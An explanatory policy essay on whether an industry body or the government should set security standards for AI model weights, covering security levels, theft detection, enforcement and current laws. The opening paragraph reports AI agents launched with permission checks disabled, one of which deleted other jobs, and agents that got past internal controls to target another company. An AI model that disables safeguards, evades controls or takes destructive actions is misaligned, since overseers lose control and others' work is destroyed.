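ai.rud.is describes a case from the August report in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents got past its internal controls and targeted the AI company Hugging Face.

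Neither episode involved stolen weights. But an AI agent that uses an employee's account has that employee's permissions, and no background check applies to it. Industry rules on insiders would have to cover agents as well as people.

### The case for letting companies write the rules

The most obvious reason to have AI companies write the rules is that they know their own systems. An engineer who runs a training cluster knows which monitoring tools would severely slow it and which staff need to read the weights. Companies are also hiring people who know the attackers. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and quotes the head of the intelligence firm Strider as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries.

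The companies that host the models have some of the necessary knowledge. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the safety of its weights depends partly on those hosts. *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum director's testimony to a congressional subcommittee, lists all four companies as Forum members, along with Meta and OpenAI. A Forum committee could agree on who is responsible for each defence, whereas a developer writing rules alone can only ask its hosts to take on their share.

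Government rules can also become outdated. The US Department of Homeland Security ran a programme to protect high-risk chemical plants from terrorists, with guidance that included cybersecurity. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had not updated the guidance in more than ten years. Attack methods changed greatly in that time. Congress then let the programme lapse in 2023.

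AI companies can rewrite a policy within weeks. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous models, was in force in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. But industry-written rules can still be slow when many companies have to agree. In the electricity industry, NERC drafts security rules that a federal commission approves. The commission ordered NERC to write a rule on supply-chain risks in July 2016, and the rule took effect in October 2020.

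#### Could joint rules be stricter than each company's own?

Security slows research, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that better protection could cost the companies dearly. If a developer had 2,000 researchers and each lost half an hour of an eight-hour day to extra approvals and locked-down machines, it would lose the equivalent of 125 researchers. Its rivals would gain ground if it accepted this loss alone, but no company would if they all accepted it at once.

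The best reason to think that an industry body might write stricter rules than its members follow now is that each company might want more security than it can afford on its own. Anthropic's policy already separates its recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own roadmap.

The argument works only if the important rivals join SAFA. It would probably start without Meta and many developers of open models, and no American body would bind Chinese companies. Members would still be slower than those competitors, and could cite them as a reason to reject any costly rule a committee discussed.

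A disaster involving a stolen model could bring harsh laws on the whole AI industry. A similar risk led American nuclear operators to accept strict inspections from their own institute, but they did so after Three Mile Island, and no stolen frontier model has yet had a comparable effect.

### Why the rules might settle where members already are

If an industry body set its first standard at SL4, current evidence suggests that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could meet it, so the body would launch without certifying two of its founders. An SL3 standard would avoid this embarrassment because the founders could pass after modest security improvements, and the public might not notice that the standard didn't cover attacks by states.

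Committee drafting also tends to weaken the rules, because members agree most easily on measures they all have. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that eleven companies' policies include commitments on weight security, while nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. METR warns that the policies differ substantially. A committee would have plenty of shared commitments to draw on, but only those that the least protected member had already accepted.

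The card networks didn't face this problem, since merchants paid most of the cost of following their rules. AI developers would gladly be as strict with their own suppliers, such as data-labelling firms. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to its unreleased models for about two weeks, according to ai.rud.is. They did not reach any weights. Strict rules for suppliers would be useful, but a state agency can also attack the developers directly.

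#### The electricity precedent

In 2019 the GAO compared the electricity industry's security standards with NIST's cybersecurity framework and found that the standards did not fully cover it.

The auditors also criticised the size threshold that decides which facilities must follow the full set of rules, because the analysis behind it had not considered a coordinated attack on many sites in different places. An attacker could avoid the best-protected plants and hit many smaller ones, and a state could easily plan such an attack.

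An AI standards body without government oversight would be under less pressure than NERC to close such gaps. However, the GAO's finding was about the text of the rules, and it doesn't show that stricter rules would have prevented any particular attack. A general framework may also recommend things that matter little for a power grid.

#### Companies changing their own commitments

In May 2025, days before it first applied ASL-3 protections to a model, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its policy required it to stop. The previous version had excluded states and a few state-level groups, and the new version also excluded sophisticated insiders. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) goes back to 2023, so readers can trace these revisions, which is more than most companies offer.

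Earlier versions defined each safety level by goals and by specific lists of required controls. By February 2026 the company had also dropped the lists because it found them "overly rigid". The remaining goal for ASL-3 is to be highly protected against most attackers' attempts to steal weights. An assessor can check a specific control, such as whether a second employee must approve access to a file, but has to judge what "highly protected" means, and a client can dispute that judgment.

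Anthropic may have had good reasons for both changes. No developer could honestly promise to stop an insider who has administrator access and was recruited by a state, and a list written in 2024 can require a tool that is now obsolete. Even thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a generally critical commentary on the August report, accepts that a company must be able to loosen a rule on good evidence, because otherwise it would never write a strict one. But thezvi also expects that when frontier developers cross one of their own risk thresholds in a way that seems harmless, they will change the threshold or ignore it, and wants a much higher bar for changes made under pressure from a pending release.

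Joint rules would be harder to change quietly, because one company couldn't amend them by itself. But if every member needed the same exemption at the same time, they could vote for it. The standards body could require a long notice period before weakening any rule, publish the reasons, and give people from outside the companies enough votes to block the change. RAND's FASSO design gives government liaisons no vote, so they could only object.

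### How much would an SL3 standard reduce theft?

Whether the rules would be strict enough depends mostly on who is trying to steal the weights. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose a developer with security around SL2 has a 10% chance of losing its weights in any year. An SL3 standard, fully applied, would cut the risk from criminals by 75%, from insiders acting for themselves by 50%, and from states by 10%. An SL4 standard would cut the same risks by 95%, 75% and 50%. Theft by an employee whom a state has recruited counts as part of the risk from states.

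| Who the thieves mostly are | Criminals | Insiders | States | Total before | Total under SL3 | Total under SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 8% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| A mixture | 4% | 2% | 4% | 10% | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| States | 1% | 1% | 8% | 10% | 8.0% | 4.3% |

In the middle row, SL3 leaves a 1% risk from criminals, 1% from insiders and 3.6% from states, for a total of 5.6%. Adding the risks slightly overstates the chance of at least one theft. SL3 removes about two-thirds of the risk when criminals are the main threat but only a fifth when states are. In the state-heavy case, it lowers the chance that a state steals the weights over five years from 34% to 31%.

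The actual benefit for the leading companies would be smaller, because they are already close to SL3. If a developer in the bottom row already had four-fifths of SL3's protection, the standard would lower its yearly risk by about 0.4 percentage points. A newer or poorer company with weak security would gain far more.

If the industry copied Anthropic's definition of an insider and the rules therefore cut insider risk by only 10%, the total in the middle row would be 6.4% instead of 5.6%.

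#### Which row is closest to the truth?

Nobody has published a count of attempts to steal frontier weights, but indirect evidence suggests that states are likely attackers. The security company CrowdStrike said in June 2026 that hackers affiliated with China had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year, according to The Jerusalem Post. States also have the chips, engineers and motive to exploit a stolen model for years.

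But weaker attackers may also be a threat. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 while looking for weaknesses. Getting into some of a company's systems is a long way from copying its weights, but the case shows how much a few skilled people can now do with AI tools.

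AI tools could also reduce the share of criminal attacks that SL3 measures stop, assumed here to be three in four. If better tools halved that share, the criminal-heavy developer would face a 6.4% yearly risk under SL3, compared with 3.4% in the table. RAND defines its levels by the attacker a system can withstand, but a written standard consists of measures, so a company could keep every measure in place while its real security level fell.

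The table shows the number of thefts but not how much damage each does. A state might keep a stolen model for its own spies and soldiers, while criminals might sell it to anyone. A reader who fears a sale by criminals more would value an SL3 standard more highly than the bottom row suggests.

### What SL4 and SL5 would demand

The extra demands of SL4 and SL5 fall on parts of a company that a software update can't change.

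The US government keeps its most sensitive intelligence in specially accredited rooms. Visitors leave their phones outside, alarms bring guards, and the walls limit what a listener can hear or a receiver can pick up. These rooms are secured from construction onward, because a listening device is hard to find once it is inside a wall. A data centre would need similar care on a much larger scale, and it also needs constant repairs. If 3% of 100,000 chips failed each year, technicians would have to replace about eight a day. Each visit would give a technician planted by an attacker a chance to attach a device or carry something out.

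RAND's SL4 measures include hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and their effect depends on where the developer puts them. A research cluster with no customers could have a very tight cap. A service that generates a trillion tokens a day sends out about four terabytes of text, assuming four bytes per token. A thief who controlled all of that traffic could move a two-terabyte weight file in half a day, while one who could hide data in only 1% of it would need about 50 days. So a cap on a busy service works only if something else stops the thief from using most of the traffic.

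SL5 requires eight independent layers of protection, which are hard to achieve if all of them run on chips and firmware from the same few suppliers, since one hidden flaw could defeat several layers at once. A developer can inspect deliveries and insist on signed firmware, but it can't examine every circuit in a chip that another company designed and a third company made.

Background checks on staff catch some planted recruits but flag many more honest people. Suppose four of a developer's 3,000 employees work for a foreign service, and a check detects half of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It would flag two spies and about 150 innocent employees, and miss the other two spies. Many of the innocent employees might be foreign researchers the company badly needs. Reducing the number of people who can reach the weights is more dependable than vetting everyone, though a spy would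 try hard to join the smaller group.

#### Why the slow parts have to start early

Reaching SL5 could take about five years, so the SL5 Standard deals with the slowest measures first. A company can require security keys within weeks, but a new data centre takes years to design and build, and chip changes have to wait for a new generation of chips.

An industry committee would naturally start with security keys and access lists, which it could agree on in its first year, and postpone rules for buildings and chips, where the costs are large and opinions differ. Meanwhile, its members would sign contracts for data centres that could not reach SL5 without being rebuilt. A standard could avoid this by requiring SL3 at existing sites now, and SL4 or SL5 designs for any site whose construction starts after a certain year.

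Anthropic has made a softer commitment of this kind. According to thezvi, the company plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers by the time its models reach its threshold for automating AI research. The commitment doesn't require the company to reach any particular level of security.

### The parts that need government help

Some SL4 measures and much of SL5 depend on powers or information that companies lack:

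- **Vetting.** Only the government can grant a security clearance, and the investigation for a Top Secret one has often taken more than half a year. US law bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff.
- **Warning.** Intelligence agencies know things about foreign spies and their methods that they can't publish. Without that information, a committee has to guess which attacks its SL4 rules must stop.
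- **Testing.** Imitating a state attack would need legal permission for methods that would otherwise be crimes.
- **Protection.** Companies can hire guards, but investigating and arresting foreign agents is a job for the state.

Government help would have drawbacks, because security clearances would exclude many foreign researchers. It also wouldn't guarantee safety. The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI.

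Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what AI companies say about risk and what they spend on security. According to Faisal, she told the Financial Times that they could do much more and should be required to. A lack of government help doesn't explain the mismatch, because companies don't need anyone's permission to cut the number of people with access, remove spare copies of the weights, test their staff's agents and design new buildings for stricter rules. An industry body could demand all of this now, and its first draft would show whether its members were willing to write rules they would initially fail.

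## Who would detect a theft and enforce the rules?

Thieves who steal card numbers usually reveal the theft by using the numbers. Cardholders complain about payments they didn't make, and their banks look for what the affected cards have in common. Suppose 1,000 of a bank's cards have new fraud complaints. If one in 200 of the bank's customers had recently shopped at Fernhill, the invented clothing chain, about five of the 1,000 cards would show a purchase there by chance. If 60 do, the thieves probably got the numbers from Fernhill. Banks call such a shop the common point of purchase.

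The bank tells the card network, which alerts Fernhill. An investigation follows, and the cards are replaced. This can take months: thieves had been inside Hannaford's systems for almost twelve weeks when Visa warned the company. But banks can spot the pattern even if the merchant's own monitoring has failed or the merchant wants to keep quiet. The card networks also learn from each investigation which defences fail. For example, rules on checkout scripts were added to PCI DSS after years of thefts from payment pages.

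### Why stolen weights may leave no trace

A thief who copies a weight file leaves the original in place, so neither a missing file nor a strange customer bill would reveal the theft. A spy agency that runs the stolen model on its own computers has no reason to tell anyone. If a foreign company released a model with similar abilities, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company had stolen the weights, distilled the original through its public API or done the research itself.

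Some thefts would come to light when criminals sell or publish the model, as happened with the Meta model that appeared online in 2023. A developer can also train a model to give an unusual answer to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on suspected copies. This works only if the developer can send questions to the suspected copy, and the thief may remove the response through further training. Most known thefts would therefore be by criminals and careless thieves, while states could keep theirs hidden.

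Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of losing their weights in a year, and outsiders learn of one theft in five. The chance that outsiders hear of no theft in five years is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. If an industry standard halved the risk of theft, that chance would rise to 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. Because five years without a known theft are likely either way, someone who initially gave the standard a 50% chance of halving the risk should raise that estimate only to about 56%.

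A useless standard could last for years while its members pointed to the absence of known thefts, and supporters of an effective standard would have trouble proving its worth to members who wanted to save money.

### Other ways to learn of a theft

The developer is the most likely to notice a theft. OpenAI says it is adding stronger weight protection, encryption, monitoring and detection for its more capable models. But a thief who can get past a developer's defences may also be able to evade its monitoring.

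An intelligence agency that spies on the thief could learn of a theft that the developer missed. This is the closest substitute for fraud reports because it doesn't depend on the victim's monitoring or honesty. But the agency might keep quiet to protect its source, or tell only a few employees with security clearances, so a committee of engineers from several companies might never learn which defence had failed.

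*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, describes a similar problem in government testing of models. The government has classified intelligence but lacks workable arrangements for sharing it with evaluators. Khan thinks sharing the intelligence may be harder than gathering it.

A legal duty to report thefts helps only with thefts that the developer has noticed. In the example above, outsiders learned of one theft in five. If developers notice a quarter of thefts and disclose four-fifths of those, a law that made them disclose every theft they notice would raise the share outsiders learn of from 20% to 25%. Doubling the share that developers notice would instead raise it to 40%.

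Existing laws' definitions of an incident can also exclude a quiet theft. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. But lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In the final law, unauthorised access to weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a state had copied its model would not have to report the theft under that category unless it led to such harm.

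The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would close this gap. Under the version introduced in July 2026, unauthorised access to weights must be reported within 72 hours whether or not it causes harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute. The commentary's main criticism is that the new office would have no power to demand documents or investigate. The office would receive the date of the incident and the reason it is reportable, with further details left to later regulations.

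The commentary recommends following aviation, where people who promptly report their own near misses usually avoid punishment and a separate agency with legal powers investigates crashes. A similar policy for model weights could encourage developers to report suspicious access before they know whether anyone copied the weights. But under FASSO, the industry body that RAND designed, an incident report could trigger a new audit and possibly the loss of a certificate, so developers would have a reason to wait until they are sure.

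The federal government may already require some reporting. The news aggregator AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) states that the White House made reporting of AI security incidents mandatory in October, with unclear penalties. Without a known penalty, the requirement puts little pressure on companies to report embarrassing incidents.

Employees are more likely to know about neglected defences than about a theft. An engineer may see that a checkpoint has sat on an open server for months, but probably wouldn't know that a spy had copied it. Whistleblowers' warnings about such neglect are useful because they can come before a theft. Whistleblower protection is common in frontier AI rules, though New York's RAISE Act lacks it, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The July version of FRONTIER also lacked it, although its confidential reporting channel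 would accept submissions from anyone.

### Who could shut out an offender?

An AI standards body would need a backer with as much power over developers as the card networks have over merchants.

| Who could act | Power over a developer | Motive to use it | Antitrust obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Very strong, because nobody can train a frontier model without chips | Weak, because they would lose a huge customer | Small if one supplier acts alone, large if several agree |
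| Insurers | Modest, because a developer can go without cover | Weak for thefts that nobody discovers | Small for prices and terms, larger for a joint refusal to insure |
| Large customers | Moderate, and greater if many want the same certificate | Mixed, because they worry more about their own data | Small if each decides alone |
| Government buyers | Strong over developers that want federal work | Strong, but agencies also want the models | None for the government's own purchases |
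| Other developers | Weak, unless they also sell cloud services | Mixed, because they could be next | Large |

Cloud and chip suppliers come closest to having the card networks' power to cut off customers who break the rules. But Google sells computing to Anthropic while competing with it, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in the developers they host. A supplier that cut off a developer it had invested in would damage its own investment, and one that cut off a rival would look like it was using security as an excuse.

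Nvidia sells chips to almost every developer and has a strong interest in selling more. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Even if that is true, Nvidia is unlikely to be a good inspector of its customers' security, because it has trouble tracking its own chips.

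Eviction could also make a theft more likely, because the developer would have to move its weights to another data centre in a hurry. A supplier could instead refuse to provide new capacity until the developer fixed the problem. That would hurt a company competing for computing power without forcing it to move its weights.

Insurers have a financial reason to care about a client's security, but an undiscovered theft never leads to a claim. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer could charge badly run plants more because a serious reactor accident is hard to hide. An insurer of AI developers would have almost no record of past thefts for setting premiums, and the harm a stolen model did to third parties could exceed any coverage it was willing to sell.

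A bank that uses a model wants to know that its confidential documents are safe. If a thief copies the weights, the bank's service continues and its documents may be untouched, since developers can store them separately from the weights. Customers could still make certification valuable by demanding it in contracts, as they did with SOC 2 reports, but they might accept a certificate that covers customer data and omits the training cluster.

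The government has a direct interest in keeping weights from foreign states. It could make security a condition of federal contracts, but Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict conditions could put developers off. The government also has informal power. In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to delay one of its own, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stricter AI laws. An administration could use the same power to demand better security, but it could just as easily drop the demand.

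#### What antitrust law allows

US antitrust law generally lets a company decide for itself whom to do business with, but an agreement among competitors to shut someone out is much riskier. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private wires to a Texas broker without giving him a hearing. In a 1985 case about a cooperative of office-supply retailers, the court held that expelling a member isn't automatically illegal unless the cooperative has market power or controls something essential for competing.

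An AI standards body would face more legal risk the more that developers needed its certificate to do business. The neutral appeals panel in RAND's FASSO design would reduce that risk by letting a company contest its exclusion. Clear published rules and outside assessors would also make it easier to show that the body's purpose was security.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that developers need a third party, public or private, to pass security information between them without breaking antitrust law. A bill introduced in July 2026 would create an antitrust exemption, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). It would let companies share information about AI security threats in good faith, directly or through groups such as the Frontier Model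 Forum. They could also agree to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models if they gave written notice first. The attorney general could go to court to stop abuses.

The exemption would help developers warn each other about an attacker. It would be much less useful for punishing a member, because the sponsors' summary covers deploying risky models but doesn't mention cutting off a company with poor security.

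### How the electricity industry's rules became binding

NERC, the electricity industry's reliability organisation, began in 1968, three years after a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. Utilities wrote its rules and followed them voluntarily. They had good reason to cooperate, because a failure on one company's lines can spread to its neighbours within minutes. But in the 1990s, new competition between power companies made them less willing to bear costs for each other's benefit. NERC asked Congress for enforceable rules, but the proposals stalled for years along with wider energy legislation.

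On 14 August 2003, several high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not trimmed. A software fault had silenced the alarms in its control room, so its operators didn't understand in time what was happening. The failure spread through eight states and Ontario and cut off power to about 50 million people. A joint US and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and others had broken NERC's voluntary rules. It recommended making the rules mandatory, with penalties.

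The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made reliability standards for the US power grid mandatory. It provided for a single organisation to write the standards and fine companies that broke them, supervised by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency. FERC can reject a standard or order the organisation to write one on a particular subject. FERC gave the role to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 2006, and the first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. FERC approved the first binding cybersecurity standards in 2008.

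The change gave legal backing to NERC, an existing body, and the industry still drafts the rules. SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, could develop in the same way, and its early work on standards and auditors would still be useful. But it would be starting near where NERC was in 1968, and NERC gained its powers only after almost four decades and a disaster.

The blackout was obvious to everyone, and engineers could trace it to particular trees. A quiet theft of weights would not put the same pressure on Congress unless someone used the stolen model for a spectacular attack and investigators could prove where the model came from. AI developers also depend on each other less than utilities do, because a theft from OpenAI doesn't stop Google's models from working.

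### Where government enforcement falls short

Legal powers don't help much without enough staff to use them. The number of investigators enforcing HIPAA, the American health privacy law, shrank as complaints grew. Courts can also overturn completed cases. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out a $4.3 million penalty against the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which had lost patients' data on an unencrypted laptop and two USB drives.

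Staffing enforcement should be easier for AI than for health care. HIPAA's 60 investigators were far too few to cover every hospital, clinic and health insurer in the country, but 60 people watching six developers would mean ten for each. It would be hard to hire people who understand large training clusters, though, because developers can pay them far more.

Governments can be slow to work out the details of a law. In 2022, Congress passed a law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, officials had still not decided which incidents count, according to Khan. If an AI law left an agency to define "security incident", the definition could take as long, and the industry could replace its models several times in the meantime.

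Political changes can end an enforcement body. *Congress moves at tech pace* cites the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to investigate major hacks. In 2024 the board identified what had gone wrong in an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. But it was not established by statute, and a departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating a breach of American telephone companies. The July version of FRONTIER would at least have created its regulator by statute, but it provided no money and no fixed term for the official in charge.

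A regulator also needs the power to refuse approval. Khan notes that under OpenAI's proposal, a government centre would test models before release but couldn't block them, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. An understaffed centre that missed the deadline wouldn't delay a release. A similar deadline for security inspections would let a company pass by waiting.

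### What the law requires in December 2026

Federal law punishes people who steal trade secrets, but no federal statute specifies how well an AI developer must protect its weights. Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has rules that apply to models sold there.

| Law or bill | Status | Who sets the security standard | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Each developer, in a published framework | State officials, mainly from what developers disclose |
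| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Each developer, in its own framework | State officials |
| Illinois' AI Safety Measures Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The law requires safeguards, and developers choose most of the details | State officials |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; following the code is voluntary | The code sets objectives, and each developer names the attackers it aims to stop | The European Commission's AI Office |
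| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Bill | Each developer, with no binding federal safety standard | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | A new regulator, through its conditions for approving models | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Anthropic's draft | Draft under revision | No specific standard for weights in published accounts | Evaluators registered with the government, whom developers may pay |

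#### State laws

SB 53 lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, which officials can check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that the law takes this approach because companies have most of the expertise and strict rules could quickly become outdated, but governments still need evidence for future policies. The law requires developers to describe how they protect their unreleased model weights.

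A company could therefore comply by publishing an honest account of mediocre security. It would risk a penalty only if it broke its own framework or misled the public about it, and officials can't easily detect either from a redacted description. The maximum fine was $10 million per violation in an earlier version but is now $1 million, which a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in about every 18 minutes.

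RAISE resembles SB 53 but has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois comes closest to requiring actual protection. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, its law will require large developers to adopt safeguards that protect weights from theft, tampering and unauthorised access from January 2027. The law doesn't specify which thieves the safeguards have to stop, so companies at SL3 and SL4 could both claim to comply.

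#### The European code

The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Independent experts, with input from companies and others, drafted a code of practice that explains how developers can meet this duty. The code isn't part of the law, but the law recognises it as a way to show compliance, according to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*.

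A developer that follows the code has to state which attackers its security is meant to stop. It can choose them, but they must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The insider requirement matters because Anthropic, for example, excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 protections. The code also lists security measures, which developers may replace with others that achieve the same objectives, and asks developers to report a theft of weights within five days of learning about it. The AI Office can seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, far more than any of the state laws allow.

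The code doesn't require protection against the most capable states. It also has the AI Office inspect what companies promise to do, and a regulator abroad may struggle to check who can enter a data centre in Texas.

#### Proposals in Washington

According to Hashim and colleagues, the three main bills before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The bills differ on who does the testing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would both rely on independent organisations to check developers. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

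The SAFE AI Act, a separate proposal from RAND's hypothetical regime of the same name, would set binding safety standards and place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and public release. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. It is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, argued that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

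All three bills concentrate on what models can do, but an earlier federal draft from June 2026, which led to FRONTIER, covered weights directly. According to Roll Call, it would have required developers' frameworks to explain how they secured unpublished weights, and licensed private organisations would have checked compliance twice a year. Checking a company against its own framework would catch failures to meet its commitments, but not commitments that were too weak.

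Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would also use private evaluators. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Evaluators would still worry that an unfavorable result could lose them a client's future work.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. Poor protection of weights would not meet that test by itself. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise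 the draft, according to Stanciuc (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December they agreed that each company would hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models by the end of the month. A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

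The agreement includes Meta, which would probably not be in SAFA at first. The agreement's auditors could take on weight security later, but their job now is to monitor models, and each company hires its own auditors.

### Developers, governments or competing private regulators?

ARI accepts that developers have the best technical knowledge and should advise on the rules, but it objects to companies writing the rules that bind them when they could benefit from weak oversight. It argues that the three leading developers have all weakened or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop them. It wants mandatory standards, with the government having the final say on requirements and penalties. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, made the same demand in a letter to Senate leaders.

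ARI's evidence is mostly about testing and releasing models, where a strict rule can cost a company sales. Companies have more reason to protect their weights, so they may take security rules more seriously than rules on testing and release. But Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its protections had to stop, which shows that developers can loosen security commitments too. ARI's remedy also depends on a regulator with the staff and political support to resist the companies, which HIPAA's enforcers often lacked.

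AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' approach on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. However, publishing security commitments does less good than publishing safety tests. Outsiders can check a developer's safety claims by trying the released model, but they can't try to steal its weights to check the security.

Ball shares the concern about slow regulators but wants more than disclosure. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and each developer could choose one to certify it. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, with safeguards against competing through leniency. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, thinks a single regulator would adapt too slowly and that nobody yet knows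 which approach is best. Ball would also regulate whole companies instead of individual models, which suits weight security because an unreleased model needs protecting as much as a released one.

The lawsuit protection would solve a problem with RAND's FASSO, which would rely on cloud suppliers or rivals to punish a developer that failed certification. Instead, the developer would lose its protection from lawsuits, which is valuable. The government could withdraw its approval from a private body that was too lenient.

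Competition between private bodies would work badly if nobody could tell which ones were preventing thefts. Developers would quickly see which body was cheaper and more convenient, but they might never learn which one prevented more thefts. The government could test the bodies directly, for example by hiding dummy checkpoints and publishing how many each body's inspectors found.

There may also be too few developers to support a market of private regulators. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If three private regulators shared five developers, each would have one or two clients, and losing a client could put a regulator out of business. Khan suggests that having the government do the assessments could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. ARI wants the government to do the job at first and hand it over gradually if a healthy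 private market develops.
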